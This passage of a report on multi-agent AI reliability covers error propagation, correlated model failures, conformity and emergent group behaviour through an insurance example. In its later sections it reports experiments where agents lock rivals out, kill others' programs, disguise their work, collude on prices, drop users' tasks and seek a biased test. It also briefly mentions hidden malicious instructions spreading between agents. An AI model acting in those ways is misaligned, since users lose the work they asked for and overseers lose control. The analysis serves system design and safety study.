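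*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if *n* agents handle separate parts of a task and the whole fails when any part is wrong, the chance of failure is at most *n* times that of one agent, and that an orchestrator that detects errors lowers it. With five agents that each have a 5 per cent error rate, the chance of failure is 22.6 per cent, the same as in a five-stage chain with no correction. An orchestrator that caught and fixed half of the errors would lower it to 11.9 per cent. The theorem is correct and useful, but the paper checks it against the figures of 17.2 and 4.4, which measure extra work, not chances of failure.

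Kim and colleagues' other results also make it hard to attribute most of the differences between layouts to error growth. After they controlled for efficiency and the other coordination measures, error growth did not significantly predict performance on its own. In the version published in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a related effect that took into account how well a single agent performed did remain significant. Single-agent performance was the most robust predictor of whether a team would help. In the earlier version, teams generally did worse than one agent on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

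The type of task also mattered. Teams with an orchestrator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations at the same time. Independent teams did 70 per cent worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each step depended on the one before. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

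Newer models still have these problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. Yu and colleagues tested two Qwen3.5 models and one older Qwen model in six layouts, on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Giving false information to a single agent lowered accuracy by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points, while putting the same false information into the agents' shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

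The strongest of the three models was the most accurate in every layout without false information, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in the teams when the shared input was wrong. A better model therefore started with higher accuracy but was not necessarily more resistant to false information. This is a problem for the insurer, whose agents all read the same claim record. Once the wrong date is in that record, each agent that might have noticed it starts from the same mistake.

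Yu and colleagues also offer some support for predicting a whole system's behaviour from that of single agents, as the formula does. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these measurements along the links between agents. The combined measurements ranked conditions by how strongly the whole system would react to errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 (1 would be a perfect ranking). They predicted the size of the reaction much less accurately. A deployer could reasonably use such a model to compare two designs, but not to promise that 8.9 per cent of claims will be wrong.

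Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider first whether they need autonomous agents or whether a fixed workflow would do. Using fewer stages would also reduce errors. By the formula, with *d* at 0.1, a chain of two stages gets 9.3 per cent of claims wrong, half as many as a chain of five. This holds only if the extra work doesn't cause the remaining agents to make more mistakes. In Barrak's study, Gemini alone answered 92.4 per cent of the exam questions correctly, and three copies in sequence answered 93.5 per cent correctly.

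### Structured handoffs

In a structured handoff, the sender fills in fields that the deployer has specified, and software checks them before the receiver starts. This mainly lowers *e*. The insurer's claim record could require dates in the form 2026-07-03, which would prevent the assessment agent from confusing day and month. If the intake agent left out the date, the software would stop the claim. In the travel example, the booking agent would detect that it had no departure airport.

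If a third of new errors arise at handoffs, as a third of failures did in Cemri and colleagues' sample, and the fields prevent them all, *e* falls from 5 to 3.3 per cent. With *d* at 0.1, the five-stage error rate then falls from 18.5 to 12.8 per cent. This rough estimate suggests a large improvement for a modest amount of programming, though real forms would not prevent every such error.

Barrak found much larger gains in some cases. Compared with a simple pipeline, a structured one changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +36.2 percentage points, with increases in 17 of 24 comparisons. The largest gain came when Claude filled all three roles on the programming questions. Something other than the handoff must explain much of that gain, because Claude answered 53.5 per cent of those questions correctly alone but about 96 per cent as the planner in the structured pipelines, before it had handed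 anything to another agent. The prompt or the required answer format may explain the increase.

Structure also has drawbacks. Barrak reports that the structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as simple single-model baselines, and that the median response time rose from about 2 seconds in light settings to 20 to 25 seconds in heavier ones. Agents can also fail to produce the required format. *MASLab* (2025) found that format errors caused between about a fifth and more than half of one system's failures, depending on the benchmark. That system used a small model that is now old, and the insurer can have software reject a badly formatted record and request another.

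A more serious limitation is that checking the format confirms only that the field contains a valid date. The software will accept "2026-03-07" even though the customer wrote 3 July.

Fixed fields can even cause omissions. Suppose the customer adds a note that she came home on 3 July and found the television ruined by a storm on 28 June. She was insured on 28 June but not on 3 July, so if the form has only one date field and the intake agent enters 3 July, the insurer will wrongly reject her claim. Keeping the original note with the record would let the assessment agent catch the error, provided it reads the note.

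### Requests for clarification

An agent lowers *e* when it asks about missing information instead of guessing. It can also raise *d* by questioning something that looks wrong, since this may correct an inherited error. Reid and colleagues recommend telling agents to ask and training them to do so. They give no measurements of how much this helps, but Cemri and colleagues' figure of 6.8 per cent suggests that agents often fail to ask when they should.

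The insurer can enforce some requests for clarification in software. For example, the software can return a claim to intake whenever the date field is empty, regardless of what the assessment agent would have done. This doesn't help when the field contains a plausible but wrong date, such as 7 March, because the assessment agent has no reason to question it.

If the assessment agent asks the intake agent whether 7 March is correct, the intake agent may look at its own record and say yes. It should have to reopen the form and quote the characters that the customer wrote. In this case those characters are ambiguous, and only the customer can say which date she meant. Asking her may take days, so the insurer might ask only when the other reading of the date would change the decision on the claim.

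### Checks against the original task

A system can fail even when every agent has completed its own part. A whole-task check compares the final result with the person's original request. It works like an extra stage with a high *d*. If five stages leave 18.5 per cent of claims wrong, and the insurer uses a final check to find and correct 60 per cent of those errors before payment, 7.4 per cent of claims remain wrong.

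Cemri and colleagues added such a check to ChatDev, a system in which agents write software by playing the roles of a company's staff, and task success rose by 15.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the check can help, but they also found that verifiers have limits. For instance, a check that only confirms that a program runs would pass a program that does the wrong thing.

The check needs something to compare the result with. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that gave a confident probability in a forecasting task, although the later stages had never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. The insurer's audit agent has a similar weakness, because it only compares the other agents' records with one another. The original task was to pay only for losses that the policy covered. To check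 that, the audit agent would have to consult the form and the policy before the payment.

Even then, the audit agent could read 03/07 as March 7, like the intake agent did. The insurer could reduce this risk by having a simple program apply the date format printed on the form.

### Anomaly checks

An anomaly check looks for signs of trouble in the work passed between stages, using fixed rules or another model. It raises *d* at the handoff where it runs. The insurer could flag any claim filed more than 60 days after the incident date. Since the customer files in July, the rule would catch 7 March. It would miss a misreading that moved the date by only a week, even if the policy had expired during that week.

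Singh and Pawar's results show why plausible errors are hard to catch. They asked models to look for suspicious figures in the researcher's output without access to the filings. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87 per cent of the errors. All the models found most of the wrong percentages but had more difficulty with dollar amounts, because an altered amount often remained believable for a large company. They did not test errors of less than 5 per cent, which would presumably be harder still to find.

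False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are wrong, and a check flags 80 per cent of the wrong records and 10 per cent of the correct ones. It flags 40 wrong records and 95 correct ones, so about 70 per cent of the alarms are false. A claims manager who sees this every day may start to approve flagged claims without reading them, which would lower *d* again.

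*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a list of warning signs that could help monitors detect failures early. The list comes from discussions that ended in wrong answers, so it can't show how often the same signs appear in discussions that end well. A deployer would have to measure that on its own successful runs before using the signs to stop a payment.

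### Rollback

Rollback returns a system to a saved state after somebody finds an error, so that the work can be corrected. Singh and Pawar's final check could not correct the errors it detected. Rollback doesn't make agents less likely to err or more likely to notice an error. Reid and colleagues recommend saving states during long tasks and allowing a period in which the organisation can still cancel an action, but they give no figures on how well this works.

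The saved state has to come from before the error. If the insurer saves each claim after intake and returns to that point, the wrong date is still in the record, and the assessment agent will approve the claim again. The insurer has to go back to the customer's form. Before repeating the work, it should also change something, such as the instruction on how to read dates, or the intake agent may make the same mistake.

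Other agents may already have used the wrong result. If the insurer has copied the date into a letter, a fraud database and a monthly report, restoring the claim record leaves those copies wrong. The insurer could correct them if it had a list of every place that received the date. Payments are harder to reverse, so the insurer could hold each approved payment for an hour. That would leave time to run the anomaly and whole-task checks and cancel the payment without having to ask the customer to return any money.

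### Malicious instructions

Malicious instructions, such as a sentence hidden in a receipt, can spread along the same links as accidental errors. Structured fields leave less room for such text, since a date field can't hold a sentence. The insurer can't assume that its agents will stop attacks as often as they correct misread dates, because an attacker can keep rewriting the text until the agents accept it.

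## Why agents built on the same model fail together

All four of the insurer's agents run on the same model, so an attacker who finds text that fools one can expect it to fool the others. For the same reason, mistakes that no attacker caused, such as the misread date, can recur across agents.

The shared origin that supports trust therefore also weakens redundancy. The insurer can apply one test result to every instance of its intake agent, but it should expect every instance to struggle with the same kinds of receipt. Researchers call the use of the same or closely related base models across many agents a model monoculture. Reid and colleagues list the resulting "monoculture collapse" as one of six main ways a single organisation's agents can fail.

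Engineers call it common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a flaw. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

### The arithmetic of three reviewers

Suppose three instances review each claim and the insurer follows the majority. Each reviewer is wrong on 10 per cent of claims. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

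3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Now suppose that 5 per cent of claims contain something that misleads all three, such as an ambiguous date. Each reviewer is still wrong on 10 per cent of claims overall, so it must be wrong on about 5.3 per cent of the rest. If those other errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

This is twice the previous figure, although no reviewer has become less accurate. Adding reviewers doesn't help much either.

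| Reviewers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared flaw in 5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Unanimous verdicts also become less reliable. If reviewers can only approve or reject, three independent reviewers who all agree are wrong about once in 730 times. With the shared flaw, they are wrong about once in 17. A claims manager who sees three approvals has no way to tell this false consensus from real agreement.

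A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of *n* reviewers into an effective number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two reviewers. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. In the example with the shared flaw, *ρ* is about 0.47, so three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones and nine are equivalent to 1.9. However many reviewers the insurer adds, they can't be equivalent to more than 1/*ρ*, or about 2.1, independent ones.

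The formula only accounts for pairs of models, which can hide the worst cases, where every model on a panel is wrong and no vote can give the right answer. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two panels can have the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair, yet differ in how often this happens. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models he tested failed on the same 17 (5.2 per cent), whereas a standard statistical model based on the correlations predicted 2.1 per cent.

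Question format also mattered. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple choice, at least one model answered each correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. The insurer's agents read dates and set sums without a list of options, so their work is closer to the written-answer test.

### Programs written separately

Much of this reasoning rests on an experiment by Knight and Leveson. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions together and using the majority's output. This assumes that the versions fail independently. To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a simple program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from one specification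 and were told not to discuss the work with one another.

In a million tests, six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. In two tests, eight programs failed. Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result in borderline cases because of rounding.

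Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They also warned that the result might not extend beyond the one problem they studied.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents, which used five coding tools and a range of models, wrote 48 working programs in three programming languages from the same specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

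Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But more than half of the single programs had never failed, so voting mostly protected against the few bad ones. It couldn't correct a mistake that two members of a group shared.

Using different prompts does much less to prevent shared failures than using different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems with three styles of prompt. Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model and 42 per cent when all five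 came from the same style of prompt. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs. An insurer that gives three copies of one model differently worded instructions should therefore expect little extra protection, particularly on unusual claims.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, covering 71 of the models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, covering 349 models and usually offering ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

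Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for a deployer to find two excellent models with different weaknesses.

Some of the agreement comes from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found cases where the models agreed because the test was flawed. Bad questions can hardly account for all the agreement, since it also appears in studies that don't use the same answer keys, such as the programming experiments.

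Newer models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. The panel was 72.0 per cent accurate, and its best member was 71.8 per cent accurate. On two similar datasets, the best member clearly beat the panel.

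Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items that had divided them. An insurer's claims may be more clear-cut. But even on the easiest items, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Each of the three most similar pairs in the panel combined models from different vendors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, for example, while the two OpenAI models had one of 0.44. Josef Chen also found that the vendor makes only a modest difference, with an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of tasks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting vendors or model families may overstate how diverse a system is.

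### When agents defer to the majority

Agents that don't share a flaw can also reach a false consensus through conformity, when some of them see the others' answers and abandon their own correct ones. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested this in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, using a design borrowed from Solomon Asch's experiments on people. Six agents gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question before the agent under test answered.

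GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 24 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Across the five main models, the figure ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. In another version of the experiment, the six agents answered correctly for several rounds before giving a wrong answer, and GPT-4o's figure rose to 38 per cent. Four of the five models did worse in this version, so a good record made a later error more persuasive. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may conform less.

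Conformity can do as much damage as a shared flaw. Suppose again that three reviewers are each wrong on 10 per cent of claims and that their own errors are independent. This time the second and third see the first one's verdict, and each switches to that verdict in a quarter of the cases where it would have disagreed. The majority is then wrong on about 6 per cent of claims instead of 2.8 per cent.

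Blind voting prevents this. Each reviewer works in a separate context, and software records all three verdicts before any reviewer sees another's. In the example, the majority's error rate falls back to 2.8 per cent. But if a shared flaw made all three reviewers wrong on 5 per cent of claims, blind voting would leave the rate at 5.8 per cent, because they would make the same mistakes separately.

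Reviewers who never see one another's answers also can't learn from them. When the six other agents gave the correct answer, Qwen2-72B corrected its answers to 56 per cent of the questions it had got wrong alone. The insurer can keep some of this benefit by recording the reviewers' first votes and letting them discuss a claim only if those votes differ. If the reviewers first vote two to one to reject a claim and then unanimously approve it, the claim probably deserves a person's attention.

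When a discussion has to be open, varying the speaking order is a weaker measure. If the same model always speaks first, its typical mistakes influence every case. Rotating the order spreads that influence among the models, although it does little if all the speakers are copies of one model. It can also reveal conformity. If the insurer runs the same 100 claims with two different speaking orders and 15 verdicts change, the order may be affecting the result. The insurer should first repeat some claims in the same order to see how much the verdicts vary anyway. Weng and colleagues always had the tested agent answer last, so their results don't show how much the order matters.

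Another remedy is to assign one agent to argue against the majority. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, found that such a devil's advocate reduced conformity, mainly in the models most prone to it, such as Gemma2 and Llama3.

A dissenter doesn't always help. In one of Weng and colleagues' tests, a single agent gave the correct answer against five wrong ones, and Qwen2-72B's error rate rose from about 30 to 40 per cent. They suggest that a lone dissenter can make conformity worse, but this one had answered wrongly in all the earlier rounds, so Qwen may have treated it as unreliable. An insurer that assigns a dissenter should probably rotate the role, because an agent that objects to every claim soon has a poor record.

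After the rounds that built up trust, simply asking the models to check their answers cut Llama3-70B's error rate from 44 to 23 per cent but raised Qwen2-72B's from 31 to 45 per cent.

### Models that grade their own family

Many organisations use one model to grade another's work because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim, Garg and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as correct. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

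This could lead the insurer to choose the wrong model. Suppose its current intake model gets 100 of 1,000 records wrong and a competitor's gets 70 wrong. The judge, which runs on the current model, makes the same mistake on 50 of those 100 records but on only 10 of the competitor's 70, and it marks everything else correctly. The judge therefore counts 50 errors for the current model and 60 for the competitor's, so the insurer keeps the worse model.

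The judge can conform to the agent's view if it reads the agent's answer and reasoning before forming its own. To avoid this, the insurer can have the judge answer first and compare afterwards, which is blind voting with two voters. The insurer shouldn't rely on having the judge reason at greater length, because step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation between judges from 0.39 to 0.46 in Kohli's experiment.

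Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model against known correct answers. For example, the insurer could have a person grade 300 records and count how many of the wrong ones the judge had passed.

A partial check is also possible without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give two models a pair of statements of which exactly one is true. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. The insurer could ask each model whether a loss happened by 30 June and, separately, whether it happened after 30 June. In the paper's tests on written answers, this check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors. It would miss the error in the storm claim, though, because two models that both read 03/07 as 7 March would wrongly accept the first statement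 and reject the second, without contradicting themselves.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Identical agents can also get stuck in the same place. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler without an orchestrator. Each agent usually picked the most obvious next problem and claimed it by writing a file that marked it as taken.

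This worked while there were hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could choose a different failing one. Then the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which was effectively one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler that he could treat as correct. His new test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result worked, the bug wasn't in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the program could return some of Claude's files to GCC and try again to narrow down the fault. This let each agent work on a different bug in a different file. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took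 a further technique.

The agents eventually produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor, at a cost of just under $20,000.

The agents' problem here was duplicated effort rather than false consensus, since anyone could see that Linux didn't compile. GCC helped because it provided a standard of correctness that didn't depend on Claude, and because it let Carlini divide a task that had seemed indivisible. Running 17 or 30 instances of Claude would have done neither. The insurer has no equivalent of GCC for claims, but it has smaller references of this kind, such as a shop's sales records, the weather service's storm dates and past claims that people decided.

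### What a second vendor is worth

Evidence is mixed on whether buying models from several vendors, the obvious response to monoculture, reduces shared failures. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim, using two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With the first classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared acceptance only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the second, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9 per cent) than for models from the same family (8.4 per cent).

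The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, both accept the same one with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the insurer's two checkers each accept 10 per cent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2 per cent of them. Replacing one checker with an equally accurate model from a second vendor would reduce this to 3.3 per cent if it lowered the correlation to 0.26. But if the new model accepted 15 per cent of false claims, at the same correlation of 0.26, both checkers would accept 4.3 per cent, and the insurer would gain nothing by paying for a second vendor.

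Josef Chen found the same pattern in voting. When he grouped models in threes regardless of quality, the majority vote did worse on average than the best model in the group, by 10 percentage points on the harder questions. A mixed group of three models matched for accuracy beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 between different models. By the formula, three copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.2 independent reviewers, and three different models to about 1.6.

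Whether this is worth the money depends on the number of claims and the cost of an error. If 2 per cent of claims are false and each one that gets through costs 500 dollars, cutting shared acceptance from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent saves about 9 cents per claim. On 50,000 claims a year, the 4,500 dollars saved might not cover a second contract and a second set of tests. The same reduction would be cheap for an agent that controls access to a customer database, where one error could cost millions.

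Running every agent on one model also has advantages. The insurer can test that model thoroughly and correct a flaw in every agent with one change. With three models, the insurer has to find three sets of flaws and repeat the work after each vendor's updates.

For most of the insurer's claims, evidence from outside the models is a better check than a second model. A program that applies the form's date format, or a shop's confirmation of a purchase, works even when all the models share the same mistake. Where there is no such evidence, a second model of similar quality is worth considering, provided it votes without seeing the other votes. Agents from different vendors can still pick up bad habits from one another, as they did in the AI Village, a public experiment where a mailing list spread among agents running different models.

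## Group behaviour that no single agent shows

Agents that each behave sensibly can do harm together, even when they share no flaw. Suppose the bank's payment system slows down. If an instance of the payment agent gets no reply, it waits ten seconds and asks again. Sixty instances doing this send six requests a second. If the bank can handle only four, the backlog grows and nobody gets paid.

Researchers call behaviour emergent when it arises from interaction and no agent shows it alone. Because people also use the word for anything surprising, it helps to have a test with three conditions:

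- The behaviour appears when the agents work as a group.
- It is absent when each agent runs alone on the same inputs.
- It changes when the pattern of interaction changes, such as who sees whose messages or who acts first.

The jam at the bank passes the test, because one instance alone sends a request only every ten seconds, which the bank can easily answer. The jam also disappears if the insurer puts all requests into a single queue. The misread date fails the test, because the intake agent would misread it even with no other agent present.

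### Building a game together

In August 2026, Anthropic published a series of experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings. Running on the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw.

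In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that real attacks probably gain more from coordination than this comparison suggests. Many agents can act before a defender responds, and an agent can use another's discovery to decide where to look.

Because the agents in that group hardly depended on one another's work, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent submitted its changes as pull requests (proposals to merge new code into the main version). Eighty agents on Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests and eighty on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876, but they closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet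 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of what they wrote.

All the games were bad, so the share of merged changes and the amount of shared code are weak indicators of the result's quality. The measure of code sharing is also ambiguous, because Anthropic defines it in words, without a formula. It takes the proportion of each file that other agents wrote, then averages this over an agent's files, giving more weight to files the agent wrote more of.

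Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 1,000 of the 10,000 lines in another, so other agents wrote 10 per cent of the first file and 90 per cent of the second. The agent's score is 0.18 if the weights are its share of each file (0.9 and 0.1), and 0.83 if they are the number of lines it wrote in each. Anthropic's wording fits the first reading better, but on that reading the agent looks solitary even though it wrote most of its code in a file written mostly by other agents.

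Anthropic also varied how it organised the swarms. One set of instructions let the agents form their own teams, another prescribed the teams, and a third appointed one agent as chief executive. The form of organisation made little difference, but the choice of model made a lot. The experiment is therefore useful for comparing models as teammates, but it can't show whether a swarm did worse than one agent would have, because Anthropic doesn't report a run in which a single agent built the same game.

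### Agents that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created code branches named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another but still ran into similar failures.

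These choices probably fail the second condition of the test, since an agent working alone would likely pick the same name. Only the resulting collision needs a group. This is clearest in an experiment where agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the programs sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A single program would have needed about 22 hours to send that many requests.

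Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common rules, but warns that the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. A sole deployer can limit each agent's request rate in software without waiting for the agents to agree, as the insurer can with its queue for the bank.

### Collusion on prices

In a Bertrand game, sellers of the same product set their prices and buyers go to the cheapest, so competition should push the price down towards cost. Anthropic had between three and eight agents play, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings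 board.

Collusion meets the first two conditions by definition, because a lone seller has nobody to collude with. The evidence on the third is weaker. Competing shops also match prices, so matching alone does not prove collusion. A matched price that stayed well above cost would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic gives no figures for this.

A deployer usually wants its own agents to cooperate, so collusion harms the deployer only where it relies on them to compete or act independently. The insurer would have this problem if it ran several agents that bid against one another for repair work. Closing their message channel might not stop them from colluding if they could all see the previous bids.

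### Three agents with incompatible tasks

The most destructive behaviour came from an experiment that Anthropic based on something it had seen in real use. Three instances of the same model each had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times per model.

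Instances of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the shared machine and disguised their own work. Anthropic sorted the endings into force (one agent shut the others out), passivity (all but one gave up) and truce. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle at all. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out first and made peace later, so greater capability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

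Agents that agree to a truce can still fail their principals. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

The conflict required more than one agent, but it began with a person's mistake, since no set of agents could have carried out all three instructions. The insurer could prevent it with a register that allows only one agent at a time to rewrite a given system and refers any second request to a person. Anthropic changed the model but not the arrangement, so the results show that the model affects how such a conflict ends, but not how much it would have helped to tell the agents about one another at the start.

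### Facts that only one agent holds

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents supported the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent supported the right one. Over 400 runs per model, groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

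This comparison separates the group's failure from the model's ability better than the game or the pricing experiment does. The same model could weigh the evidence when given all of it, so the loss came from dividing the evidence among agents that didn't pool it properly. It is an imperfect case of the test because no group member started with the same inputs as the single agent.

These groups might have done better if their agents had believed one another more readily, but the same trust would hurt agents with a dishonest source. In another experiment, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. The test had only one liar, which the agent could catch by comparing reports. Several sources repeating the same lie would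 be much harder to detect.

### Better for business, worse on ethics

A team of agents can cooperate smoothly and still act less ethically than one of its members would alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents in twelve scenarios, mainly using Claude Opus 4.1. In ten, a consultancy answered a client's request. These were based on cases in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or individual. The other two were software tasks. In the consultancy scenarios, the single agent received the list of the team's roles and had to simulate their discussion, so it also had the idea of consulting different specialists.

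One client was a bank that wanted to make 25 per cent more from its loans. It pointed out that its most profitable customers were often poor or from minorities, because they refinanced more and paid more late fees. A single agent refused to help exploit these customers and proposed fairer products. It scored 2 out of 7 for business value and 7 out of 7 for ethics, which Shen and colleagues measured against principles adapted from Claude's constitution. A team of agents recommended targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records to justify this to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business value and 2.5 for ethics.

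Across the ten consultancy scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. They refused more often, and refusals earned nearly full marks, but without the refusals the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which system wrote each proposal also preferred the single agents, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams. Only one person rated each of the 74 proposals, so it's unclear how much raters would have agreed.

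The software tasks needed no such judgement. One was to write a program that recommends news articles likely to attract many views, while avoiding misinformation. In one pair of runs, misinformation made up 20 per cent of the single agent's top 50 articles and 88 per cent of the team's. One agent on the team wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but another wrote ranking code that put articles with higher misinformation scores first.

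### Whether agents leave ethics to one another

Shen and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. An agent in a team may treat ethics as another agent's job, and a reviewer may make this worse by giving the appearance of oversight. Some transcripts fit this account. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work. One agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and did not mention the conflict.

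Other explanations fit much of the evidence at least as well. An agent that sees only a request for financial projections may not know there is an ethical problem, in which case it isn't leaving the problem to someone else. Shen and colleagues found that managers tended to drop ethical constraints when they divided up the work. The 88 per cent result may have been an ordinary programming error. The code sorted articles by "priority", which would make sense in a list of suspicious articles for a moderator to check.

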